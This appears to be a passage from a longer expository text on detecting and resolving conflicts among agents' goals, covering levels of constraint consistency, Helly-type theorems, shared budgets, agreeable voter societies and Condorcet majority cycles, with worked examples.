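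To tell a dead end from a conflict, we have to delete the dead ends and see what remains. This is called enforcing the level. Suppose S interferes with P, Q and R, but they don't interfere with each other. There are 27 ways to assign channels to P, Q and R. Enforcing level 4 deletes the six in which all three channels differ, because they leave no channel for S, and 21 remain. When all four users interfere with each other, those six are the only valid choices for P, Q and R, so deleting them leaves nothing and proves the conflict.

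### How high a level guarantees a solution

Dechter's 1992 theorem shows that strong (k + 1)-consistency guarantees a solution when every constraint involves at most two variables and every variable has at most k possible values. We can find one by choosing values one at a time, in any order, without going back to change any.

The proof resembles the argument that a minimal conflict group cannot have more members than there are options. Suppose we have given channels to many users and the next user finds all k channels taken. For each channel, pick one user who already has it and interferes with the new user. These users, at most k of them, leave no channel for the new one. Strong (k + 1)-consistency rules this out because it guarantees the new user a channel after any valid choice by k or fewer others.

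With three channels, the theorem requires level 4. Level 3 is not enough, because the four users are strongly 3-consistent but have no solution. The same example works for k + 1 users and k channels, so the theorem's level is the lowest possible for every k.

With three channels, testing every group of four users is enough if everyone interferes with everyone, since any larger group contains four users who conflict. The test can fail when only some pairs interfere. Suppose five users form a ring, each interfering with the two next to them, and a sixth user with a powerful transmitter interferes with all five. Whatever channel the sixth user takes, the ring has two left. Those two would have to alternate around the ring, which is impossible with an odd number of users. If any one of the six leaves, the rest can share the three channels without interference. The six users are therefore a minimal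 conflict group, and even testing every group of five misses the conflict. Larger odd rings give larger minimal conflict groups.

This network doesn't contradict the theorem, because it isn't strongly 4-consistent. Enforcing level 4 may create constraints on three users at once, such as "P, Q and R must not all use different channels". Dechter's general theorem covers constraints on up to r variables and requires level k(r − 1) + 1. With three channels and constraints on three users, the required level rises from 4 to 7. Enforcing level 7 can create constraints on six users, which raises the required level to 16.

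Two channels are the exception, because the required level stays at 3 when enforcing that level only creates constraints on two variables. Path consistency is then enough to decide whether any set of pairwise requirements on yes-or-no variables can be met, and the number of steps grows with the cube of the number of variables.

### Width of the constraint graph

Dechter's level depends on the number of values. Freuder's *A Sufficient Condition for Backtrack-Free Search* (1982) relates the difficulty of a search to how the constraints link the variables. In any ordering of the variables, each variable shares constraints with some number of earlier ones. The largest such number is the width of that ordering, and the **width** of the graph is the smallest width of any ordering.

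If the width is w and the network is strongly (w + 1)-consistent, we can choose values in the best order without changing earlier choices, because each new variable has at most w earlier neighbors and this level of consistency guarantees a value that fits all of them.

Users along a road who interfere only with the next user have width 1, so arc consistency is enough. A ring has width 2 and needs level 3 consistency. The four users who all interfere with one another have width 3, because the last user in any ordering has three earlier neighbors, so they need level 4.

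Either Freuder's or Dechter's result can require a much lower level than the other. For a ring of 100 users with ten channels, Freuder's requires level 3 and Dechter's requires level 11. For 100 users who all interfere with one another and have two channels, Freuder's requires level 100 and Dechter's requires level 3.

Enforcing a level of consistency can also raise the width by adding constraints between variables that had none. Arc consistency never does this because it only removes values from each variable's list, so the guarantee for chains and other trees still holds. With path consistency on a ring, we have to include the new constraints when measuring the width.

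### Checking and propagation

Enforcing a level is a form of propagation because each deletion becomes a constraint that later steps can use. It is therefore far more powerful than testing the same small sets separately.

*The Collapse of the Bounded Width Hierarchy* (Barto, 2014) illustrates this with the constraints x = y, y = z, z = w and x ≠ w, where each variable is 0 or 1. Checking triples misses the conflict, as in the earlier loops. Propagation over x, y and z derives x = z. Propagation over x, z and w then derives x = w, which contradicts x ≠ w.

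The same method works for a loop of any length. With 20 variables, 18 such steps lead from the first variable to the last, each involving at most three variables. Checking every set of 19 variables would find no conflict. Comparing neighboring constraints failed earlier because it passed on only the possible values of single variables. This method records a new relationship between two variables that may have had no constraint between them.

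With two values, the links from P to Q and from Q to R always determine the link from P to R. It is "same" if the two links match and "different" if they don't. With three values, if P differs from Q and Q differs from R, then P and R may use the same channel or different ones. This is why path consistency makes no progress with the four users.

Recording constraints on three users at a time helps detect the conflict in the ring with the powerful transmitter. Once the transmitter has a channel, each user in the ring must have one of the other two, so users two places apart must share a channel. Combining these requirements around the odd ring eventually forces two neighbors to share a channel. Level 4 therefore detects the conflict in every odd ring of this kind, however many users it contains.

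*Graph Homomorphisms and Universal Algebra* (Bodirsky, 2026) describes a method that takes less computation, called singleton arc consistency, and compares it to how people solve Sudoku puzzles. The method tries one value for one variable, runs arc consistency, and deletes the value if a contradiction follows. On Barto's loop, trying x = 0 forces y, z and w to be 0 as well, which contradicts x ≠ w. Trying x = 1 likewise fails, so x has no possible value. The method finds no contradiction for the four users, because putting P on channel 1 leaves channels 2 and 3 for each of the others, and arc consistency stops there.

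### Parity constraints

Raising the level does not always solve the problem. Suppose six people sit on four committees of three, and every two committees share exactly one person. Each person casts a single yes-or-no vote, which counts on both of their committees. Three committees require an even number of yes votes, and the fourth requires an odd number.

No set of votes satisfies all four committees. Each yes vote counts in two committees, so the total across committees must be even, but their requirements add up to an odd number. Any three committees can be satisfied. If the committee that requires an odd number drops out, everyone can vote no. If another committee drops out, the person it shares with that committee can cast the only yes vote.

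Propagation can find this contradiction by combining requirements. When two committees share one person and each requires an even number of yes votes, combining their requirements counts that person's vote twice, so it cancels out. The other four people must then cast an even number of yes votes. A procedure that records constraints on only two or three people cannot store this new requirement, because it involves four.

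With more committees, this growth can defeat any fixed level. Keep the rule that each person sits on two committees and each committee has three members, but arrange the committees so that any loop of shared members passes through many of them. Now combine the requirements of m committees, where m is less than the length of the shortest loop. They have 3m seats. Without a loop, they share at most m − 1 people, so at most 2(m − 1) seats cancel out. The combined requirement therefore involves at least

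3m − 2(m − 1) = m + 2

people. If the shortest loop passes through 20 committees, the contradiction appears only after we combine all the committees. On the way there, the first combined requirement to cover at least 10 committees joins two that each cover at most 9, so it covers between 10 and 18. It must involve at least 12 people, and a procedure that can record constraints on at most 11 people cannot reach the contradiction this way. Longer loops defeat higher limits.

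This calculation covers only adding requirements. Bodirsky's proof, which builds on a result by Feder and Vardi, covers everything the k-consistency procedure can derive. It shows that for any fixed k, some set of parity constraints, each on three variables, has no solution but still passes the procedure.

Gaussian elimination, the standard method for solving simultaneous equations, can find such conflicts. It quickly determines whether any given set of parity constraints can be satisfied, and it can handle equations that involve many variables, which local propagation cannot record.

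### The bounded-width theorem

Barto and Kozik's bounded-width theorem, published in 2014, and the sharper version in Barto's paper rule out a range of cases in between, in which some kinds of constraint would need level 5, others level 12, and so on.

The theorem concerns a **constraint language**, which is a fixed, finite set of constraint types over a fixed, finite set of values. "Same" and "different" on two values form such a language. For any language, one of two things is true:

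- Propagation that looks at three variables at a time and records constraints on two of them decides every problem in the language.
- No fixed level decides every problem in the language.

Here, "deciding" a problem means finding a contradiction whenever there is no solution. The languages that no level can decide are those that can simulate linear equations, the simplest of which are parity constraints. Feder and Vardi had conjectured that such equations were the only obstacle, and Bodirsky notes that the question stayed open for many years. Bulatov independently proved essentially the same sharper result. An algorithm can determine which case a given language falls under.

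The procedure needs an adjustment when a constraint involves more than three variables. Suppose a rule forbids four switches from all being off, and four agents each require a different switch to be off. Any three switches can be off together, so the conflict appears only when all four are considered at once. In general, the procedure must consider as many variables at once as the largest constraint contains, but it still needs to record constraints on only two of them.

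The theorem distinguishes the size of a conflict from the size of the steps needed to find it. Loops of "same" and "different" links have minimal conflict groups of every size, but steps involving three variables are enough to find them all.

The three-channel problem falls under the other case when any list of interfering pairs is allowed. *On the dynamic width of the 3-colorability problem* (2013) derives this from the widely held assumption that P ≠ NP, which says roughly that some problems are hard to solve even though their solutions are easy to check. The bounded-width theorem implies the same result without that assumption, because constraints that require two variables to differ can simulate parity constraints when there are three possible values.

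Letting the level rise slowly as the problem grows doesn't help either. *Promise Constraint Satisfaction and Width* (2021) reports a stronger form of the theorem, which says that any language that can be decided at a level growing more slowly than the number of variables can also be decided at a fixed level. With three channels, the hardest networks therefore need a level roughly proportional to the number of users.

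### Finding who is in conflict

The members of a group can know that it is in conflict without knowing who is responsible. Suppose T and U join the four users. T interferes with P and U, and U interferes only with T. The **deletion algorithm** finds a minimal conflict group by leaving out one user at a time. It discards that user for good if the rest are still in conflict, and keeps the user if the rest can all have channels.

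| User left out | Group tested | Result | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| T | P, Q, R, S, U | Conflict | Discard T |
| P | Q, R, S, U | Compatible | Keep P |
| Q | P, R, S, U | Compatible | Keep Q |
| U | P, Q, R, S | Conflict | Discard U |
| R | P, Q, S | Compatible | Keep R |
| S | P, Q, R | Compatible | Keep S |

The algorithm ends with P, Q, R and S, and it needs to test each user only once. It kept P because the group without P was compatible. Later discards only made that group smaller, so P is still essential to the conflict at the end.

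The deletion algorithm tests the whole group, then runs one test per user. QuickXplain, which splits the group into parts, needs fewer tests when a conflict involves only a few users in a large group. For a conflict among four of 1,000 users, the deletion algorithm runs about 1,000 tests, while QuickXplain runs a few dozen.

*Managing Conflicts in Goal-Driven Requirements Engineering* (van Lamsweerde, Darimont and Letier, 1998) requires a set of conflicting goals to be minimal, meaning that removing any one goal removes the conflict. This requirement excludes uninvolved members such as T and U.

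A group can contain several minimal conflict groups, and the order of the tests determines which one the algorithm finds. Suppose T interferes with Q, R and S but not with P. Then P, Q, R and S still conflict, and so do Q, R, S and T. If the algorithm leaves out P first, the others remain in conflict, so it discards P and ends with Q, R, S and T. If it leaves out T first, it ends with P, Q, R and S.

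The number of minimal conflict groups can grow exponentially with the number of agents. Suppose a loop has ten links, nine "same" and one "different", and two agents insist on each link. A minimal conflict group contains one of the two agents for each link, so the 20 agents form 2¹⁰ = 1,024 such groups. With 20 links and 40 agents, there are more than a million.

### Choosing whom to drop

To end every conflict, we have to drop at least one member of each minimal conflict group. A set of agents that includes at least one member of each is a **hitting set**. Dropping any hitting set is enough, because every group in conflict contains a minimal conflict group. In the loop of ten links, each of the smallest hitting sets consists of the two agents who insist on the same link. Dropping ten agents, one from each link, would leave the remaining agents in conflict.

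We can choose without first listing every minimal conflict group. We find one, choose the smallest set that includes at least one member of every group found so far, and test whether everyone else is compatible. If they aren't, we find another minimal conflict group among them and choose again.

In the example where T interferes with Q, R and S, suppose we first find the conflicting group P, Q, R and S and drop P. The remaining users still conflict, and the deletion algorithm returns Q, R, S and T. Dropping Q instead resolves both conflicts, because Q belongs to both groups. P and T can then share channel 1, R and U can share channel 2, and S can use channel 3.

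When this process stops, its repair drops as few agents as possible, because any repair must drop at least one agent from each group already found. But finding the smallest hitting set is NP-hard, and the process may need many rounds. The smallest set may also not be the fairest or least disruptive. If some users matter more than others, we can give each user a weight and look for the hitting set with the lowest total weight.

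### Treewidth and the cost of an exact answer

Each test in these procedures must determine whether a whole group is compatible, and **treewidth** gives a limit on how much work that takes. It is defined by grouping the variables into overlapping sets, called bags, so that each constraint's variables all appear together in at least one bag and the bags form a join tree. The treewidth is one less than the size of the largest bag when the bags are chosen to make the largest as small as possible.

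A chain has treewidth 1 and a ring has treewidth 2. The four users have treewidth 3, and so does any ring of four or more users with a powerful transmitter in the middle. Treewidth equals Freuder's width if we count the links that propagation may add and order the users to make the width as small as possible.

Suppose there are n variables with d values each, and we have an arrangement with treewidth w. We can list the allowed combinations for each bag and pass deletions between neighboring bags, as with any join tree. This takes a number of steps roughly proportional to

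n × dʷ⁺¹

For a ring of 100 users with three channels, we can put user 1 in every bag together with two neighboring users. This makes 98 bags with at most 27 combinations each, or 2,646 combinations, compared with 3¹⁰⁰ assignments for the ring. Leaving out a user never raises the treewidth, so each test in the deletion algorithm has the same upper limit as the test of the whole group.

If the treewidth is w, enforcing consistency at every level up to w + 1 decides whether the problem has a solution, whatever the constraints require. A committee whose conflict goes undetected at every level up to k must have a treewidth of at least k.

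The amount of computation rises quickly with treewidth. At treewidth 20 with three channels, a single bag can have more than 10 billion combinations. This is an upper limit, though, and some problems with high treewidth are easy. If 21 users all interfere with each other, the treewidth is 20, but three channels are obviously too few.

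## Goals stated as ranges, and a shared budget

When each agent accepts one unbroken range of a single quantity, such as a price or an hour, checking every pair is enough to find any conflict, no matter how many agents there are. But when users share three radio channels, checking every group up to a fixed size can miss a conflict, however large that size is.

*Voting in agreeable societies* (Berg, Norine and colleagues, 2008) gives the example of people who share a house, each comfortable within some range of temperatures. Suppose three people's ranges are 17 to 21 degrees, 18 to 20 and 19 to 24. Every pair of ranges overlaps, and 19 degrees, the highest of the three lower limits, suits everyone.

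If every two ranges overlap, the largest lower limit, x, lies in all of them. By definition, no range starts above x. No range ends below x either, because it would then miss the range that starts at x.

Pairwise compatibility also guarantees a conflict-free group when each agent sets a separate range for each of several quantities, such as a price and a delivery date. If every two agents are compatible, there is a price that suits everyone and a date that suits everyone, so the agents can choose both. With two quantities, such a goal is a rectangle on a graph. With any number of quantities, it is called a **box**.

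The guarantee fails when a goal links the quantities. Suppose three agents have these goals for x and y:

- x is at least 2.
- y is at least 2.
- x + y is at most 3.

Setting x and y both to 2 satisfies the first two agents. Setting x = 2 and y = 1 satisfies everyone except the agent who cares only about y, and setting x = 1 and y = 2 satisfies everyone except the agent who cares only about x. Satisfying all three goals would require x + y to be at least 4 and at most 3.

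### Helly's theorem

These three goals are **convex**, which means that an agent who accepts two outcomes also accepts every outcome on the straight line between them. Intervals and boxes are convex too. By Helly's theorem, if agents have convex goals over d quantities and every d + 1 of them are compatible, then the whole group is compatible, however large it is. With two quantities, checking every group of three is enough.

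Eduard Helly stated the theorem in 1913. The First World War delayed his proof until 1923, and Johann Radon published one first (Amenta, De Loera and Soberón, 2015, *Helly's Theorem*). Radon's proof starts from the fact that we can split any d + 2 points in d dimensions into two sets so that some point is a weighted average of the points in each set. With four points in a plane, either one point lies in the triangle formed by the other three, or the points form two pairs whose connecting segments cross.

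To find the split for points p₁, …, p_d+2, we look for numbers a₁, …, a_d+2, not all zero, such that

Σ aᵢ = 0 and Σ aᵢpᵢ = 0

This gives d + 1 equations, one for the sum and one for each coordinate, in d + 2 unknowns, so a nonzero solution exists. We put the points with positive numbers in one set and the rest in the other. Moving the negative terms across the equals sign leaves two equal sums with the same total weight, and dividing by that weight gives the shared average.

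*Helly-type problems from a topological perspective* (Paták and Patáková, 2026) shows how Helly's theorem follows. Suppose four agents have convex goals in a plane, and every three are compatible. Then for each agent i there is a point pᵢ that the other three accept. If the segment from p₁ to p₂ crosses the segment from p₃ to p₄ at q, agents 3 and 4 accept q by convexity, because they accept both p₁ and p₂. Agents 1 and 2 also accept q, because they accept both p₃ and p₄. If instead p₄ lies in the triangle formed by the other points, agent 4 accepts all three corners and therefore p₄, which the other agents already accept.

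So four agents with convex goals in a plane cannot form a minimal conflict group. By the same argument, a minimal conflict group in d dimensions has at most d + 1 agents, so checking every group of d + 1 agents finds every conflict.

### Helly numbers

The **Helly number** of a kind of goal is the smallest h such that any finite group of agents with such goals is compatible whenever every h of them are. It equals the size of the largest minimal conflict group these goals can form. Loops of "same" and "different" requirements have no finite Helly number, because they form minimal conflict groups of every size.

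| Kind of goal | Helly number | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Intervals | 2 | The largest lower limit lies in every interval. |
| Boxes | 2 | Agents can settle each quantity separately. |
| Subtrees of a tree | 2 | The starting point farthest from the root lies in every subtree. |
| Convex sets in d dimensions | d + 1 | Radon's split rules out larger minimal conflict groups. |
| Convex sets, whole-number points only | 2ᵈ | Among more than 2ᵈ such points, two have a whole-number midpoint. |

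A rail network without loops illustrates the entry for trees. Suppose each company serves a connected part of the network, and every two companies share a station. Pick any station as the root, and find each company's nearest station to it. Let t be the one farthest from the root, and choose a company whose nearest station is t. Any other company shares a station with the chosen one, and its own nearest station is no farther from the root than t. Its line from the shared station to its own nearest station therefore passes through t, so every company serves t.

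Whole-number outcomes make larger conflicts possible. Suppose a firm is buying machines for two sites, x for one and y for the other. Four managers have these goals:

| Manager | Goal | Whole-number choice that suits the other three |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | x + y is at least 1 | x = 0, y = 0 |
| 2 | x + y is at most 1 | x = 1, y = 1 |
| 3 | x is at least y | x = 0, y = 1 |
| 4 | y is at least x | x = 1, y = 0 |

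All four goals can be met only at x = y = ½, so there is no conflict if the sites can share one machine equally. If they can't, the four managers form a minimal conflict group, whereas convex goals in two dimensions never produce one larger than three when machines can be shared.

Doignon proved in 1973 that 2ᵈ is the exact limit for whole-number points. A result of Hoffman, reported by Amenta and colleagues, explains why. The Helly number equals the largest number of corners a convex shape can have when its corners are the only whole-number points it contains. Each coordinate of a corner is odd or even, which gives 2ᵈ patterns. If a shape has more corners than that, two of them have the same pattern, and their midpoint is another whole-number point in the shape. A cube with sides of length 1 has exactly 2ᵈ corners and contains no other whole-number points. For ten quantities, requiring whole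 numbers therefore raises the size of group to check from 11 to 1,024. If d quantities can vary freely and k must be whole numbers, Amenta and colleagues give the Helly number as (d + 1)2ᵏ.

A fixed list of options can cause the same trouble for boxes. Suppose a room has controls for temperature and brightness. One agent wants at most 20 degrees, another at least 20, a third a brightness of at most 5, and a fourth at least 5. Settings of 20 and 5 suit everyone. But if the room has only four presets: 22 and 5, 18 and 5, 20 and 7, and 20 and 3, then each agent rejects a different one. Any three agents can agree on the preset that the fourth rejects, but no preset suits all four.

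Halman proved that, for boxes in d dimensions and any fixed list of options, if every group of 2d agents has an option they all accept, then some option suits everyone. Only the tightest lower and upper limits on each quantity matter, and at most 2d agents set them, so an option that suits those agents suits everyone. With one quantity, it is enough to check pairs. Even if a thermostat has only a few settings, one of them will suit everyone as long as every two agents accept a common setting.

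### Goals with gaps

An agent who can meet early or late, but not at midday, has a goal with a gap. Even one such agent can make the pairwise check unreliable. In the three-day example, Ann and Cory each accept two consecutive days, and only Bob's goal has a gap.

When every agent may have a gap, the Helly number is no longer finite. Suppose a working day has eight one-hour slots, and each of eight agents is busy in a different slot. Each agent's free time then forms at most two unbroken ranges. Any seven agents can meet while the eighth is busy, but no slot is free for all eight. The same construction works for larger groups if the day has as many slots as there are agents. Smorodinsky and Keller (2026), in *New Quantitative Bounds for the (p,q)-Theorem for Unions of Convex Sets*, credit Larman with showing in 1968 that goals made of several convex pieces have no finite Helly number in general.

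The trouble is that each agent can add a gap to the time the group shares. The agents who are busy in the second, fourth and sixth hours, one agent each, all have two stretches of free time, but the time they share is in four pieces. A theorem that Amenta published in 1996 shows that checking groups of k(d + 1) is enough if the outcomes that any set of agents accepts in common always form at most k separate pieces, each convex, closed and bounded.

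For one quantity and two pieces, that means groups of four. Smaller groups are not enough, as an example from *A Helly-Type Theorem for two-component convex sets* (2026) demonstrates:

| Agent | Accepted values |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0 to 1, or 2 to 4 |
| 2 | 0 to 1, or 3 to 5 |
| 3 | 0 to 2, or 5 to 6 |
| 4 | 2 to 3, or 4 to 5 |

Any three of the four agents can agree on a value, but no value suits all four. Agents 1, 2 and 3 all accept 0, agents 1, 2 and 4 accept 3, agents 1, 3 and 4 accept 2, and agents 2, 3 and 4 accept 5.

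### A shared budget

Suppose three agents share a budget of 100 units and each needs 40. Any two together need 80, which fits within the budget, but all three need 120.

In a larger group, the conflict can appear only when every agent is included. If ten agents each need 11 units, any nine need 99, which is within the budget, but all ten need 110, which exceeds it. In general, this happens when each of n agents needs more than 1/n of the budget but no more than 1/(n − 1) of it.

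Each agent's goal here is just a lower limit on one number, so it may seem odd that pairs are not enough. The budget links the numbers. If x and y are the first two agents' shares and the third agent gets the rest, the goals are:

- x is at least 40.
- y is at least 40.
- x + y is at most 60.

In units of 20, the three goals from the start of the section are x ≥ 2, y ≥ 2 and x + y ≤ 3.

Dividing a whole budget among n agents takes n − 1 numbers, because the last share is whatever remains. Each new agent therefore adds a dimension. The goals are convex, so by Helly's theorem they are all compatible if the goals of every (n − 1) + 1 = n agents are compatible. But n agents are the whole group, so the theorem never reduces the check to smaller groups.

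The condition for agreement is different when many agents have views on one public budget. Suppose 1,000 residents each accept a convex set of ways to divide a town's money among schools, roads and parks. Two numbers describe a division, however many residents there are. If every group of three residents could agree on a division, all 1,000 could agree on one.

If agents need private shares of the budget, they are compatible exactly when their needs add up to no more than the budget, so a single sum replaces all the group checks. Addition also identifies the minimal conflict groups, which are over budget but fit if the member with the smallest need leaves. Suppose four agents need 50, 30, 30 and 20 units out of 100. Every pair fits, and so does every group of three except the one that needs 50, 30 and 30, which is the only minimal conflict group. Meeting the smallest needs first satisfies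 as many agents as possible, and here it leaves out only the agent who needs 50.

### How many agents one outcome can satisfy

When a group is in conflict, some outcome may still satisfy most of it. The **fractional Helly theorem** gives a minimum. Suppose n agents have convex goals in d dimensions, and at least a fraction α of all groups of d + 1 agents are compatible. Then some outcome satisfies at least βn agents, where

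β = 1 − (1 − α)^(1/(d + 1))

With two quantities, if 87.5% of the groups of three agents are compatible, some outcome satisfies at least half of all the agents (1 − 0.125^(1/3) = 0.5). If 99% of the groups are compatible, that minimum rises to about 78%.

Katchalski and Liu proved in 1979 that a minimum of this kind exists. For ranges of one quantity, we can prove a weaker version by counting pairs. When two agents' ranges overlap, the larger of their lower limits lies in both ranges, so we can assign the pair to the agent with that limit. There are at least αn(n − 1)/2 compatible pairs and n agents, so some agent is assigned at least α(n − 1)/2 pairs. That agent's lower limit satisfies at least that many other agents, or roughly a fraction α/2 of the group.

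Kalai and Eckhoff later found the formula given above, which is the best possible. *Helly-type Problems* (Bárány and Kalai, 2021) describes the kind of example that shows why it can't be improved. Suppose price is the only quantity, half the agents accept any price, and the rest each insist on a different price. Two agents conflict only if both are insistent, so about three-quarters of the pairs are compatible. The formula guarantees a price that half the agents accept, and no price satisfies more than half plus one.

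Bárány and Kalai report that when outcomes must be whole-number points, groups of d + 1 agents are enough to guarantee that some outcome satisfies a fixed share of the agents, while guaranteeing one that satisfies everyone takes groups of 2ᵈ. The share doesn't approach 100% as α approaches 1. The four managers illustrate why, since every three of them can agree but no purchase suits all four.

When some pairs of box-shaped goals are incompatible, the largest group of agents that one deal can satisfy may be smaller than the full theorem would suggest. Suppose half the agents each insist on a different price and accept any date, while the other half each insist on a different date and accept any price. About half of all pairs are compatible, but no deal satisfies more than two agents. For goals over d quantities, *A fractional Helly theorem for boxes* (2014) therefore requires the share of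 compatible pairs, α, to be above 1 − 1/d. Above that level, according to *Fractional discrete Helly for pairs in a family of boxes* (2025), Eckhoff showed that some outcome satisfies at least a fraction 1 − √(d(1 − α)) of the agents. With two quantities and 98% of pairs compatible, that fraction is 80%.

None of these results makes the pairwise check sufficient for a shared budget. If 1,000 agents each need 40 units out of 100, every pair is compatible, but no division satisfies more than two agents. The fractional theorem would require information about groups of 1,000 agents, because specifying a division of the budget takes 999 numbers.

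### Agreeable societies

Berg and colleagues ask a similar question about voters. Each voter approves a range of positions on a line, such as a left-right political spectrum. If every group of m voters includes k who approve a common position, then at least (k − 1)/(m − 1) of all voters approve the same position.

When k = 2 and m = 3, every three voters include two who can agree. Let y be the leftmost right-hand end of any voter's range. The ranges of voters who reject y all lie entirely to its right. If there are any such voters, let z be the leftmost right-hand end among their ranges. Nobody can reject both y and z, because that voter and the two voters whose ranges end at y and z would be three people with no two in agreement. Everyone therefore accepts y or z, so at least half the voters accept the same position.

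Half is the most we can guarantee, because the voters may split into two equal camps that each accept only one position, different from the other camp's. Any three voters then include two from the same camp, who accept the same position.

In the proof for larger k, each range is like a room booking for a period of time, so two overlapping ranges need different rooms. The smallest number of rooms needed equals the largest number of bookings in progress at once, which here is w, the largest number of voters who accept one position. Voters who agree on a position are in different rooms, so no k voters from the k − 1 fullest rooms can all agree. Those rooms therefore hold at most m − 1 voters in total, an average of at most (m − 1)/(k − 1) per room. The other rooms are no fuller than that average, so the total number of voters, n, is at most w(m − 1)/(k − 1). Rearranging gives the theorem.

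A much stronger result holds if more than about half of every sample can agree. Berg and colleagues prove that when m is at most 2k − 2, some position satisfies all but m − k voters, even if the goals are boxes in many dimensions. For example, if some eight of every ten voters can agree, the basic formula guarantees agreement among 7/9 of the group, or about 78%, but the stronger result leaves out at most two voters, even in a group of 1,000. The number left out must be small because there cannot be three separate pairs of conflicting voters. A sample of ten containing three such pairs would have at most seven voters in agreement. So we can find at most two separate conflicting pairs, and removing those four voters leaves a group in which every pair is compatible. The full proof reduces the four to two.

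*Piercing Numbers in Circular Societies* (2020) notes that someone generally has to know everybody's preferences to confirm that some k of every m voters agree. Anyone with that information could more easily count how many voters accept each position. The theorem is more useful when the condition follows from other facts. In an example from Berg and colleagues, a street has 14 restaurants and each resident eats only at the nearest five. Any three residents make 15 choices among the 14 restaurants, so at least two of them must share one. The theorem then shows, without a survey, that some restaurant serves at least half the residents.

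Later work covers other kinds of goals. Su and Zerbib (2017), in *Piercing Numbers in Approval Voting*, survey many of these results. If every two agents are compatible, the share that one outcome must satisfy depends on the shape of the goals:

| Goals | Share that some outcome must satisfy |
|---|---|
| Ranges on a line, or boxes | Everyone |
| Ranges on a circle, such as a 24-hour clock | More than half |
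| Up to two ranges on a line | At least one-third |
| Disks, such as all sites within some distance of home | At least one-quarter |

Three workers with consecutive eight-hour shifts around the clock meet in pairs at the three handovers, but all three are never present together. Hardin showed that if the agents' ranges lie on a circle and every group of m agents includes k who are compatible, at least a fraction (k − 1)/m of all the agents can agree. On a line, the corresponding fraction is (k − 1)/(m − 1).

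For agents who each accept two ranges, Klawe, Nyman and colleagues (2013) proved in *Double-Interval Societies* that if every pair is compatible, some position satisfies at least about 26.8% of the agents. They conjectured that the true minimum is one-third. Su and Zerbib point out that earlier work by Tardos and Kaiser proves this, because it shows that three positions are always enough for every agent to accept at least one. One of the three must therefore satisfy at least a third of the agents. No higher share can be guaranteed, because Klawe and colleagues found a group of 12 in which every pair is compatible but no position satisfies more than four.

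For boxes, when any three agents include two who can agree, the largest share of agents that one outcome is guaranteed to satisfy is not fully known. *On (2,3)-agreeable Box Societies* (2009) proves that the share is at least 1/(2d), where d is the number of quantities, which gives one-quarter for two quantities. Berg and colleagues report a two-quantity example by Rajneesh Hegde in which the best outcome satisfies only three-eighths of the agents, so the guarantee of one-half for a single range does not extend to two quantities.

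## Three voters ranking three options

When agents' goals are rankings, as in a vote, a group's majority decisions can contradict one another. Suppose Alice, Bob and Cory have to choose one of three options:

| Voter | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alice | X | Y | Z |
| Bob | Y | Z | X |
| Cory | Z | X | Y |

Alice and Cory prefer X to Y, Alice and Bob prefer Y to Z, and Bob and Cory prefer Z to X. These preferences form a **majority cycle**. Whichever option the group chooses, two members prefer the same alternative to it.

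The Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, described this paradox in 1785. A **Condorcet winner** is an option that beats every other option in a two-way majority vote, and this group has none.

The cycle lets whoever sets the order of voting choose the winner, because the option left out of the first vote always wins. If the group votes on X against Y and then puts the winner against Z, X wins the first vote and Z wins the second. X wins if the group starts with Y against Z, and Y wins if it starts with Z against X.

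### Why pairs of voters reveal nothing

Each pair of voters agrees on exactly one comparison. Alice and Bob agree on Y over Z, Bob and Cory on Z over X, and Alice and Cory on X over Y. Together, these three agreements form the majority cycle, although no pair has a cycle of its own.

Two voters can never produce a majority cycle. A strict majority of two is both voters, so one option beats another only if both prefer it. If both prefer X to Y and Y to Z, both must also prefer X to Z, so Z cannot beat X. When they disagree about two options, the vote is a tie. No option can beat either voter's favorite, because that voter would not vote for it.

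In the meeting example, a pairwise check could at least find two people with no free day in common. Here every pair passes whatever the rankings are, so we learn nothing about the group from the check.

A record of what each pair agrees on is more useful. When three voters have strict rankings, at least two of them agree on how to order any two options, so the pairs' agreements include every majority decision. Combining these agreements reveals the cycle. This doesn't work in larger groups, where two voters are not a majority.

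### What triples of voters reveal

If a larger group has a cycle among three options, some three of its members have the same rankings as Alice, Bob and Cory, apart from the names of the options. Suppose majorities prefer X to Y, Y to Z and Z to X. Any two majorities share at least one voter, because each contains more than half the group. So some voter prefers X to Y and Y to Z, and therefore ranks them X, Y, Z. In the same way, some voter ranks them Y, Z, X and another ranks them Z, X, Y.

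Suppose the number of voters is odd, all their rankings are strict, and no three voters form this pattern on any three options. If majorities prefer X to Y and Y to Z, a majority must also prefer X to Z, because otherwise the three decisions would form a cycle. Longer cycles are impossible too, because we could shorten them one option at a time until only three were left. The majority decisions therefore form a ranking, and the option at the top is a Condorcet winner. With an even number of voters, some option is still unbeaten, but it may tie with others.

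The economist Amartya Sen stated the same condition differently in 1966. A group's rankings satisfy **value restriction** if every set of three options includes one that no voter ranks first among the three, one that no voter ranks second, or one that no voter ranks third. Elkind, Lackner and Peters (2022) prove in *Preference Restrictions in Computational Social Choice* that rankings satisfy value restriction exactly when they do not contain the three-voter pattern.

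To see why, divide the six possible rankings of three options into two trios:

| Trio | Rankings |
|---|---|
| 1 | XYZ, YZX, ZXY |
| 2 | XZY, ZYX, YXZ |

If all three rankings in a trio occur, every option appears in every position, so value restriction fails. If each trio has a missing ranking, a missing ranking from one trio and a missing ranking from the other have exactly one option in the same position. For example, XYZ and XZY are the only rankings that put X first, so if both are missing, no voter ranks X first.

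This also makes the test quick. It only requires noting which of the six rankings occur for each three options, not checking every group of three voters. Ten options form 120 sets of three.

A group can contain the pattern without having a cycle. Suppose Dan and Eve join the group, and both rank the options X, Y, Z. Then X beats Y by four votes to one, Y beats Z by four to one, and X beats Z by three to two. Alice, Bob and Cory still form the pattern, but X is now a Condorcet winner. If Eve instead has Bob's ranking, the cycle remains, because X beats Y by three to two, Y beats Z by four to one, and Z beats X by three to two.

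A test of triples therefore never misses a cycle among an odd number of voters, but it can flag a cycle where there is none. Once all the votes are in, counting the majority for each pair of options shows whether there is a cycle, and ten options require only 45 counts. The triple test is more useful before the votes are in. Suppose each voter may choose any ranking from a fixed list. Elkind and colleagues show that, for any odd number of voters from three up, some choice of rankings produces a cycle exactly when the list contains the pattern.

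### Single-peaked preferences

Value restriction holds when preferences are **single-peaked**, meaning that the options lie on a line and each voter likes an option less the farther it is from their favorite in either direction. The economist Duncan Black studied such preferences in 1948. They are plausible for decisions about a quantity, such as a tax rate or a temperature.

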